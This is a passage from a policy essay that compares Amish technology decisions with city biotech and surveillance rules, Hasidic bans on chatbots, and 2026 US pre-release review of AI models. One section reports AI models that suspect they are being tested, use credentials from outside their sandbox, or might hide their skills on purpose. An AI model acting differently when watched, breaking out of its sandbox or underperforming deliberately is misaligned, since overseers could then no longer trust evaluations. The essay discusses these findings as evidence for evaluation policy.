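Biogen could have gone elsewhere, but according to internal documents that Scheffler cites, its scientists wanted to be close to MIT and Harvard. Its managers also thought that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over gene splicing, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, did meet opposition in one of them, Somerville, where it gave up on a site after about 200 residents turned out to discuss it and the city considered a ban. It then opened in Boston after another local dispute and moved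 to Cambridge in 1982.

Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to renewing its permit every year. It was about to spend millions of dollars and feared that the city could stop its work at any time. The revised ordinance of April 1981 replaced the yearly permit review with a yearly inspection. The Harvard Crimson reported that the council passed it 8–1, with Vellucci against, and made companies share the cost of enforcement. A year later a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president sampled water from the sewers.

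Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and ninety communities in the area had passed rules like Cambridge's by 2024. Scheffler thinks the rules helped the industry. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), he explains that a banker lending money for a factory wants to know whether it will still have permits and sewer access in ten years. The industry's trade group and property developers later campaigned for local rules.

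The two universities are an obvious alternative explanation. The industry also flourished around San Francisco, where some firms chose towns with lighter rules. Cambridge's experience is therefore good evidence that strict local rules need not drive an industry away, but much weaker evidence that they attract one. The rules do seem to have reassured residents. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that recent disputes over laboratories in Cambridge have been about nuisance and housing, whereas fear still drives the debate in some outlying towns. The department is judging its own work, but the contrast fits Scheffler's account.

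### Cameras that came with the streetlights

About ten years ago San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The city's sustainability department promoted them as a way to measure traffic and find parking spaces. The police took more than a year to realise that some 3,000 streetlights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes. A San Diego Union-Tribune article recounts this history. PANA, an immigrant support group that campaigned against the cameras, reposted it as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

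The footage helped in a murder investigation and later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But residents had agreed to traffic sensors, much as some Amish districts had agreed to telephones that later gained cameras and web browsers. In September 2020 the mayor had the system switched off until the city could pass a surveillance law.

Other places already had such laws. Santa Clara County in California passed the first in 2016, and Seattle and Oakland soon followed. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), sets out the usual requirements. Before a department acquires a surveillance tool, it must write a policy for using the tool and a report on its likely effects. In almost every case, elected officials must then approve the purchase.

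San Diego passed its law in 2022. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describes the steps. The police draft a use policy for a tool and present it at public meetings for every council district where they plan to use the tool. They then write an impact report that takes account of the comments. A privacy board has 90 days to evaluate both documents before a council committee and the full council vote. If the council approves the tool, the police must report each year on how they used it.

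### How often cities refuse

Councils rarely reject surveillance technology. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a document urging Portland, Oregon, to pass a similar law, counted the results in seven California cities and counties. By January 2022, they had permanently rejected one proposal out of roughly 190. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places had about ten each. None had ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley had also banned city use of facial recognition, but no department had asked to use it.

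The number of proposals that councils refused is a poor measure of the laws' effect. A police chief in Davis said that his council had approved most of what he asked for, and sceptics could conclude that councils approve whatever the police want. But reviewers sent several proposals back for more work, and most policies changed before the vote. A manager in Oakland's transport department said that the process made his staff deal with matters they might have overlooked. Some departments may also have dropped proposals that they expected the council to refuse.

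The document also reports that no employee had faced discipline after a complaint, and presents this as evidence that staff follow the rules. It may equally mean that violations went undetected. *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026) reports that San Francisco's existing laws had not prevented questionable searches of licence-plate data. The city announced new safeguards in October 2026.

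Review takes time and money. San Diego's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst expected costs for staff time, consultants and legal claims, as well as disruption if existing tools were not approved. The rules can also conflict. Cities Today reports that San Diego's privacy board wanted more information about suppliers before deciding, but staff could not approach suppliers until the council had approved the tool.

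San Diego weakened its surveillance law before it had much chance to work. The law gave existing tools a one-year grace period, and a late amendment exempted officers on federal task forces. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the city did not apply the law while police unions objected, and in 2023 the mayor proposed a long list of exemptions. The council approved changes in January 2024, and databases and security cameras, among other things, no longer need public review.

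A city understandably would not want to hold a public meeting about a camera above its own back door, but exempting databases is harder to defend. Although a photograph of one passing car reveals little, a searchable record of every car can show where someone worships or sees a doctor.

### Licence-plate readers in Oakland and San Diego

Oakland shows that a city may not carry out what its council approves. In December 2025 the council voted 7–1 to keep nearly 300 Flock licence-plate cameras under a $2.25 million contract. Supporters said the cameras would help an understaffed police force. Eight months later the city still had not signed the contract, according to a local reporter interviewed in the Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026). The existing cameras kept running, perhaps under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. The extra cameras the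 police had called necessary never arrived, and the council's public safety leaders had apparently not mentioned this in public.

Residents learned how the police used the existing cameras because Oakland's law requires a yearly report. In 2025 the cameras recorded about 638 million licence plates, or roughly 1.7 million a day, and dozens of other agencies could search the records. Although the law did not limit the scale of the surveillance, it gave opponents figures they could cite.

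San Diego had meanwhile put up 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock's plate readers. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) notes that a majority of the council voted in June 2026 to continue the contract. Opposition grew, partly because people feared the federal government would use the data to find immigrants. In October, Bowen's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (2026) reported that a committee had voted to end the programme. The full council agreed 7–0 on 16 November, with two members absent. Hindmon and Rusch's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (2026) reports that several members had changed their position.

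By noon the next day, every police officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The police kept recordings they had already saved as evidence, and the city arranged for Flock to delete the rest. An Amish church could not withdraw mobile phones that fast because it would have to persuade every owner, whereas San Diego only had to end one company's service.

It is less clear that the 2022 law made the difference. The city had already switched off its first set of cameras in 2020, and a coalition of civil rights and privacy groups campaigned against both systems. The law did require a public process in which the coalition could make its case, but the same process had earlier approved the cameras.

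### What works without a shared faith

The table compares these arrangements with the Amish process.

| Process | Who decides | Evidence | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish church district | Baptised members, on questions the bishop raises | Early users, other churches and outsiders | Confession and shunning | Most still do without cars and grid power, but some hide phones |
| Rabbinical phone committee | Rabbis | Little that the public can check | Blocked numbers, and pressure from schools and families | In 2020, 70 percent had no internet phone, but 61 percent used the internet |
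| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council, after advice from residents | 75 hours of testimony | Fines and closure | Research continued under conditions, and companies came |
| Surveillance laws | Elected council, often after advice from a privacy board | Impact report and public comment | Refusing a purchase or ending a contract | One permanent refusal in seven California places by 2022, and many changes |

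Placing conditions on a technology seems to work well even without a shared faith. The Cambridge ordinance required laboratories to keep out rats and insects, and residents could support that precaution for different reasons, whether they thought gene splicing was a sin or the future of medicine. Public hearings and panels of residents with enough time to question experts don't need a shared faith either.

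Near-consensus is much harder to achieve in a city than in an Amish district. Cambridge imposed its moratorium by one vote, and the four councillors who lost could not form a separate city. A majority can act sooner than an Amish district. For example, San Diego's council reversed itself in five months. But people will hesitate to invest, as Biogen did, if they know that a few votes could end their permission.

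Cities also need a way to enforce their decisions without shunning. Cambridge could enforce its rules on laboratories because laboratories depend on buildings, drains and permits, and Harvard could not move to another town. A council can control its own police through their budget and contracts. Neither power would do much to control devices that residents can buy for themselves and carry in a pocket.

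The people who decided in these cities also gave up very little. Cambridge's councillors restricted scientists and San Diego's restricted the police, whereas an Amish member who votes against the car has to go without one. Sullivan chose residents for his board because they had no stake in the research. These cities therefore show that people without a common faith can agree to limit what an institution does on their behalf or near their homes, but not that they would accept a limit on a technology they wanted to use themselves.

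## How religious communities are deciding about chatbots

Unlike the city councillors, religious communities deciding about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to limit something their own members want to use and in many cases already use.

### The Wengerds of Holmes County

In May 2026 Erik German reported in New York Magazine that AI was catching on among the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio, where e-bikes had spread a few years earlier. The opening of his report, reposted as QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), is set in the farmhouse of Daniel Wengerd, an Old Order minister. Wengerd had given his wife a Valentine's note that she found suspiciously eloquent. He admitted that he had written it with ChatGPT's help, though he had made a couple of changes.

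His congregation has decided together to forbid smartphones and social media. It allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. "We're not just opening the door to anything," he told German.

Most of the other uses were more routine. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* lists improving emails to clients, reviewing contracts and tracking production figures. Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* adds spreadsheets and quotes Daniel's cousin Ian, who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 employees. Ian began testing ChatGPT soon after it came out and gradually decided it could be a good thing. He said he would have to close his business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. That is a stronger argument for email than for chatbots, since plenty of firms managed with email and no chatbots until 2022.

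None of the people German interviewed used a smartphone, and they went online almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old cousin who sells chickens and manages property, saw this as protection. He said he couldn't lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot questions, because at home he was riding a horse or feeding chickens.

All the users named so far are Wengerds, a family that built a well-known business in horse-drawn farm equipment. German calls them "one clan of early adopters", but the magazine's subheading, as quoted in Ethics Alarms' *Amish Integrity?* (2026), went much further, describing some sects as "all-in on ChatGPT". A reader of that blog objected that one reporter had talked to one family. The blogger replied that German had uncovered a widespread practice and used a chatty participant to explain it.

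### At most 2,000 people, roughly

The only available estimate comes from Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, who thinks that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. Amish America applies this to a settlement of around 40,000 people, which gives an upper limit of 2,000 people who have tried it (40,000 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 5 percent of the settlement. That would be less than half a percent of all the Amish in North America.

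The limit is rough because it multiplies one man's two guesses. If 60 percent were online and 15 percent of them had tried AI, the number would be 3,600. If the shares were 40 and 5 percent, it would be 800. The 40,000 also include children, so if half the settlement is under 18 and Marcus Yoder had only adults in mind, the limit falls to 1,000. But Wesner of Amish America isn't sure that the estimate includes young people, some of whom have smartphones. The limit also counts people who tried a chatbot once the same as people who use one every day.

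The estimate also assumes that people need the internet to use a chatbot, and they don't.

### A call from a flip phone

John's brother Lewis, who is 21, works for a concrete contractor. His employer asked him to research an excavating machine the company wanted to buy, but he had no computer available. His church bans smartphones, so he carries a Sunbeam, which the maker sells as a "rugged dumb phone". He used it to call 1-800-ChatGPT, which connects callers to a synthetic voice, and asked his questions. German later tried the number and hung up when the lifelike voice began to spook him.

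Lewis broke no rule that German mentions. If a minister had examined the phone, he would have found exactly what the church had approved.

The districts that replaced mobiles with call-only phones did so to keep out the web browser. Lewis reached the chatbot through an ordinary call, the one function that nearly everyone had agreed to. Someone could presumably do the same from a black-box phone on a building site or the shared telephone at the end of a lane.

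John's protection is therefore weaker than he thinks. He can't use a chatbot in bed as long as he can reach it only through a computer at work, but he could with his brother's flip phone.

A chatbot reached by telephone offers much less than the whole internet, and because it can't show pictures, it poses little of the danger that worried the churches most about smartphones. But it could make people less dependent on one another. Without it, Lewis might have called a dealer or asked someone who had driven the excavator. One such call hardly matters, but if most young men took most of their questions to the chatbot, older members would lose part of their role as the people who know things, without anyone noticing.

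So far few people seem to know about the number. An Amish woman who commented on Amish America had never heard of it, and neither had Wesner.

### Has any Amish church decided?

German lists six technologies on which Daniel's congregation has ruled, and AI isn't one of them. He says the family took up AI "without much hesitation", which suggests they didn't wait for a council meeting. Wesner treats AI as the next technology the Amish will have to decide on. Most likely, the churches concerned have approved filtered internet for business, and members have found that they can reach chatbots through it. This is tolerated individual use, not yet a trial like the one Ivan agreed with his bishop, because nobody seems to have agreed what to watch for or promised to stop.

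Chatbot use is harder to stop later when a minister is involved. Daniel helps lead any discussion of AI in his church, and he would first have to explain his own use of it for the Valentine. The Valentine also shows that limiting where people use a technology doesn't always keep what it produces out of the home. Even if Daniel wrote the note on an office computer, it ended up in his living room.

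Amish churches mostly judge a machine by what it does to the community, not by how modern it is. Ethics Alarms overlooks this when it accuses the Amish of hypocrisy, arguing that nobody can take seriously a group that embraces AI while refusing grid electricity, television and cars. It also assumes that a church has embraced AI. A fairer criticism is that a church that argued for years about where to put a telephone may have let in a far more capable technology without discussing it.

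### Bans by Hasidic leaders

Ultra-Orthodox leaders have been much quicker to rule on chatbots. The Hasidim are ultra-Orthodox Jews who belong to dynasties, each led by a rabbi called a rebbe. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the Skver dynasty banned AI and called it a window into heresy, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Times of Israel report. Rockland Daily's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* reports that the leaders of the Bobov dynasty and of both branches of the Satmar dynasty joined an early round of warnings.

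On 4 January 2026 the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey. Keene spoke to three attendees for *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* The rabbis planned a communal fast, followed by an effort to ban AI services that answer text messages, or to promote phones that block them. Such services had reached kosher phones much as the toll-free number reached Lewis's.

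Some of the leaders' objections applied even to chatbots that produce no forbidden content. One rabbi said that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear won't be able to cope with friction at home. The leaders also held that studying the Torah is holy because of the toil it takes, so having a chatbot write a commentary defeats the purpose even if every word is correct. Filtering the chatbot's answers wouldn't resolve that objection.

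In May a leader of Satmar gave an emergency address to all its institutions. Israel National News reports that he told followers to keep away from any device that gives access to AI, even an approved kosher phone. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, describes a narrower demand, to avoid phones with preinstalled AI applications. An ordinary call can reach a chatbot, so the broader rule, taken literally, would forbid the telephone unless someone blocked every chatbot's number. The narrower rule would permit Lewis's phone and would not cover his call.

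### Do people obey?

The evidence suggests that many ultra-Orthodox Jews don't follow the bans. NEWSru.co.il cites an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, in which 94 percent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week. Two-thirds asked it questions about religious law. People who avoid the internet were probably less likely to take part, so the true share is likely lower. But even a much lower figure would mean that a large part of the community isn't following the bans.

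*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) found that AI was getting through even the most restricted filtering systems in Israel. Users asked it about faith, money, sex and military service, subjects a person might be embarrassed to raise with a rabbi. The founder of the Technology Awareness Group, which filters devices for ultra-Orthodox customers, admits that the group can't yet control AI effectively. A customer asked one of its technicians in Brooklyn, who has been making phones kosher for ten years, to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp. No one had asked him to do that before. The customer had presumably accepted WhatsApp as a messaging program before the company that runs it added a chatbot.

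The Lakewood meeting bound nobody outside the communities whose leaders attended, and Byron notes that other ultra-Orthodox groups mocked it. Keene told her that a rabbi's strictness makes no difference if nobody follows his rules. He recalls a rally of some 40,000 men against the internet at a New York baseball stadium in 2012, whose organisers had wanted a total ban but settled for filters when they realised a ban was impossible. Online shops now support many ultra-Orthodox families. A guide to Hasidic New York told Keene that she had seen an advertisement for an AI seminar in a Hasidic newspaper. The local site Lakewood Alerts reported in *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* that the meeting's target was "open" AI, which may leave room for a filtered kind later.

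Other religious Jews limit what people ask a chatbot. In 2025 representatives of Chabad, a Hasidic movement that welcomes new media, approached the computer scientist Moshe Koppel with a proposal for a chatbot based on rabbinic literature. He built Rav Dicta, which he says is for study and shouldn't replace a living rabbi. Amar (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, reports that Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority on religious law. A rule like Harel's applies on any device, including Lewis's phone, but only the person asking can enforce it, and two-thirds of Tsuria's respondents were already asking such questions.

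### Mennonites and Hutterites

The other Anabaptist groups have said less. Anabaptist World's *Five things Friday roundup* (August 2026) asked Mennonite readers what Christian liberation means when a growing part of the mind is "becoming beholden to something else". The question is close to the Lakewood rabbis' worry about toil, but it was meant for discussion, and no church has to act on it.

Few public reports describe Hutterite decisions about chatbots. Maendel, a colony member, writes in *The Hutterites & Technology* that Hutterites mostly embrace technology. *Commerce with a common voice* (Piché, 2026) describes a Manitoba colony that runs an epoxy resin company with its own laboratory. Such a colony would probably treat a chatbot in the company office as another shared machine, but it might worry more about one on a teenager's phone.

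### Deciding on the category first

In June 2026 the historian Dixie Dillon Lane proposed a way for communities to keep up with new technology. Her Front Porch Republic essay, *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, responds to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, which asks for careful discernment about AI. Lane agrees but doubts that anyone can manage it one product at a time. By the time a community has considered hooks and eyes and moved on to laces and buttons, she writes, the industry will have invented the zipper and several stranger things. She expects most people to give up because they face too many decisions with too little information.

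She recommends choosing a general rule before deciding on exceptions. The Amish decided long ago that members should not own or drive cars, which gave them room to work out when they might ride in one. A school could likewise start by deciding whether to allow AI with some exceptions or keep it out with some exceptions, rather than by trying to catch up with the technology.

Amish experience with the power grid and mobile phones supports her view. The churches made a rule about grid power as a whole and could then decide on appliances one at a time. They accepted mobile phones without such a rule and had to reconsider when the phones changed.

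Lewis's call is a harder test. The table shows how different rules would deal with it.

| Rule | Does it cover the call? | How could others check? |
|---|---|---|
| No smartphones | No | Look at the phone |
| Internet only through a filter | No, because the call bypasses the filter | Inspect the computer |
| No device that can reach AI | Yes, but it also rules out ordinary telephones | Look for a telephone |
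| Block the chatbot's number | Yes, until another service offers a number | Dial it |
| No chatbots, except for agreed purposes | Yes | Ask the member, or look at recent calls |

Lane's kind of rule, in the last row, does best on coverage because the church wouldn't need to know that the number existed. It would only have to decide whether research for an employer was an agreed purpose, and it might well say yes.

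A church would find it hard to check whether members follow a rule about chatbots. Anyone can see a car in a yard, but a call to a chatbot looks like a call to a parts dealer. Chatbots are also much harder to define than cars. A member who calls a bank may be talking to one without knowing it, and WhatsApp users got an assistant they hadn't asked for. A church might do better to base its rule on what members do, such as seeking spiritual advice from a machine or letting one write their personal letters. Daniel's church could then discuss the Valentine, whichever company's program wrote it.

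Lane also says little about which of her two defaults a community should choose, and the choice matters a great deal when a technology changes quickly. Suppose 20 new AI services a year become available on approved devices, and a church rules on two of them at each of its twice-yearly council meetings. After five years it has ruled on 20 services and left 80 undecided. Members should be using none of those 80 if the default is no, but may be using all of them if it is yes. The need for near-consensus makes either default hard to change.

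If a church forbids chatbots by default and allows no exceptions, it learns nothing from its members' experience. It could instead treat exceptions as trials, for instance by letting two businesses use a chatbot for contracts and asking them to report at the next council meeting. The Hasidic bans show the danger of allowing no exceptions. Families who need AI for an online shop will use it anyway, and they have good reason not to tell their rabbi what they find.

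## Reviewing an AI system before release

In 2026 the United States government began to examine the most capable AI models before the public could use them.

### Voluntary on paper

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government see their most advanced models up to thirty days before release. Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. As Habtoor Research notes, the order left participation optional and ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance. On paper this wasn't pre-deployment review, because officials couldn't hold a model back.

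Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had already released to the public, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using it. Everyone else also lost access to both models until 1 July.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through something closer to a review. On 26 June the company released it only to a small group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public had waited at least twelve days longer than OpenAI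 planned.

That month, CNBC reported that officials had also begun deciding which companies got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. In the same report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

Critics on the left and the right call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the programme as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. An article on Just Security adds that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory scheme with no statute behind it. All of them may be right,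 since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models and had good reason to cooperate whatever the order's legal force.

Six of the companies made further promises on 29 September, when they signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

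### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress pass a law requiring AI companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The law would let the government block risky training. It would also limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI, perhaps by making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

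*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had already attacked a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

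Sacks has a point about the bill, because a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. His objection applies less to the proposed delay, which would affect the companies with the strongest models. But a delay can still benefit whoever is ahead. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months and both have to wait three months, Anthropic keeps its lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but distrusts the plan. He asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. The Amish choose ministers by lot, and a law could similarly have an independent body draw evaluators at random from a qualified pool. That would stop companies from picking their own evaluators, though someone would still have to set the thresholds.

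### Compared with a church district

The table sets federal review, as it has worked in practice, beside the way an Amish district decides.

| | Federal review in 2026 | Amish church district |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Officials, the company and partners the government has vetted | Every baptised member |
| Criteria | A framework the government has not published | Mostly unwritten, but familiar to members |
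| Burden of proof | On the government on paper, but companies have waited for clearance | On anyone who wants to change a rule |
| Evidence | Up to thirty days of access to the model | Years of watching early users, other churches and outsiders |
| Who can refuse | The government, so far through export controls and requests | The members, and the bishop by keeping a question off the agenda |

Federal review leaves out nearly everyone who will live with the result. A clerk whose employer buys GPT-5.6 had no part in it.

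An outsider would struggle to understand either set of criteria, but Amish members at least know their own. The administration reportedly finished a written framework in early August and kept it secret. Outsiders still didn't know which models it covered when Conner (2026) wrote about it in October in *The Many Open Questions*. Axios' *AI+ Government* had described the government's earlier interventions as case by case and without clear rules. Critics of the Israeli committee that approves kosher phones make much the same complaint. In an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner imagines officials giving one party's national committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the other, without anyone finding out.

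The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Before release there is hardly any evidence about how a model will affect friendships or schools, so under that standard such effects could never justify blocking it. If a company instead had to prove that its model would not harm shared life, it could never release anything. Reviewers can avoid both outcomes by allowing release with conditions, because limiting a model's use reasonably requires less evidence than refusing its release.

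The Amish learn about a technology from its early users. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* rejects government vetting partly because it holds that industry standards should grow out of experience, and it warns that licensing could protect established companies from new ones. Relying on experience somewhat resembles the Amish approach, but an Amish district can also tell its early users to stop, while an AI company's customers can't make one another stop.

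The federal government can refuse an AI model on behalf of everyone. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that it should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the action against Anthropic "arbitrary" and "post-hoc" and suspects that officials were settling a quarrel over military use of Claude. If the criteria for blocking a model were public, outsiders could judge whether that suspicion is fair.

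### Models that suspect a test

Like Ivan with his gadgets, an AI model may behave better when it knows someone is watching. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to see whether it behaved as intended. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test.

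A made-up example shows how much this could weaken a review. Suppose one model in ten would do something dangerous in real use. A review catches nine in ten of these models if they don't detect that they are being tested, and harmless models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. Now suppose a dangerous model detects the test 96 percent of the time and then behaves perfectly. The review catches only 3.6 percent of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance only from 10 percent to 9.7 percent.

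The example assumes the worst, since a model may suspect that it is being tested and still act the same way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Suspicion might explain part of that improvement, but it is probably not the main cause. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, had a similar rate of 3.3 percent, even though Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low but acknowledged that such suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

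A model that breaks into a practice network during a test has shown that it can, even if it detected the test, but a failure to break in could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it is deliberately not using it.

Evidence about people avoids this difficulty. If pupils ask one another for help less often after their school adopts a chatbot, a researcher can measure the change without relying on how the chatbot behaves when tested. But the pupils might act differently while being observed, and the researcher can't measure the change until a school has the chatbot.

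### What a second review would ask

Several writers think that people outside Amish communities should ask about such effects as deliberately as the Amish do. The Harvard philosopher Risse (2023) argues in *Learning from the Amish* that technology is never politically neutral and that regulating it should be about as central to ordinary politics as it is to Amish life. This argument is a reason to pay attention to those effects, but it leaves open who should decide and how.

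In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis in 2024, Brian Boyd borrows the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to make part of its life. Boyd thinks Americans make these choices backwards, letting a technology spread and then inventing an ethics for it. He wants communities to decide first what they want AI to serve, and then to renounce the kinds that don't serve it. His questions concern "head, heart, hands", meaning how people think, how they treat one another, and what work they still do themselves.

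In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman recalls telling students not to trust ChatGPT's facts. He then tried NotebookLM, a Google program that answers from documents the user supplies. It footnoted its answers correctly, and when he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that his documents were about social media. Its summaries would have earned a graduate student a fairly high grade. His old objection no longer applied, but he began to worry that scholars who relied on the program would never learn to read a large pile of papers and make sense of them. He asks for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about whether the tool is worth that loss.

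Zuckerman oversimplifies when he describes Amish elders evaluating a technology before anyone adopts it. E-bikes and mobile phones were often in use before a church discussed them. But his experience with NotebookLM explains why one review isn't enough. He came to his harder question about the tool because it had already passed the easier one.

Current federal review grew out of a fear of hacking, but a model could pass every hacking test and still cause other harms. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by the Center for American Progress, also lists "systemic risks" from wide use, such as mass job losses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives examples closer to daily life. Software has flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic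 minorities.

A second review could ask questions like those in the table, which also suggests where reviewers might find evidence before a wide release.

| Question | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will people turn to one another less? | A teenager who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend | Surveys of people who use earlier models |
| Will learners still gain the skill? | A student who never summarises research unaided | A trial in a few classes, ending in a test without AI |
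| Who feels the effects without choosing the system? | A worker whom software flags for discipline | Interviews with such workers, and error rates for each group |
| Can that person object? | A job-seeker with a wrong score | The appeals procedure, tried on sample cases |
| Could users give it up later? | A school that has let its tutors go | Contracts and staffing plans |

Most of these questions have no single answer for a general-purpose model, because the same model may help in a laboratory and do harm in a classroom. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, suggest that a system should be accountable to the people it affects, whether that is everyone or only some people. On that principle, a school district or an employment agency should do most of the second review itself. A national panel would decide only questions about features that reach all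 users at once, such as whether a chatbot may present itself to children as a friend.

### Agreement among strangers

Boyd sees that the main obstacle to his own proposal is that a community has to know who "we" are before it can decide what "we" want from AI. He doubts that even the head of a public school district could offer a coherent view of what education is for.

He describes an attempt to avoid this problem. With money from OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute asked about 500 people how ChatGPT should answer contested moral questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about the values behind their first answer. Participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation. About 89 percent agreed that the process had represented their preferred value fairly, even if others had not ranked it as the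 wisest.

So people can lose such a vote and still think it fair. But these voters gave up nothing by losing, which makes this an easier test than a council meeting about cars. Boyd raises a different objection, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that power lies with whoever decides what options people have. An Amish bishop has some of that power when he sets the agenda, and OpenAI would have far more if it ran the votes that shaped its own product.

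Larger exercises have found agreement on broad aims. In May 2026 California opened an online programme called Engaged California to every resident. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before release. Few people would oppose accountability in general, but disagreements would start once a panel had to hold back a model that many residents wanted. The governor's office promises that the results will help guide policy, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

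Taiwan offers better evidence that a panel can influence policy. In March 2024, its digital ministry asked about 450 randomly chosen people, meeting online in small groups, how to deal with fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-made likenesses of celebrities. Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. That July, the legislature passed a law requiring advertising platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the panel probably affected what the law said more than whether it passed. The panel's members also shared a dislike of fraud, and a panel on chatbots for teenagers could not count on such simple agreement.

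None of the participants in these cases could refuse a product themselves. The residents' board in Cambridge could not either, but a council with real power was waiting for its advice.

### An algorithm for job-seekers

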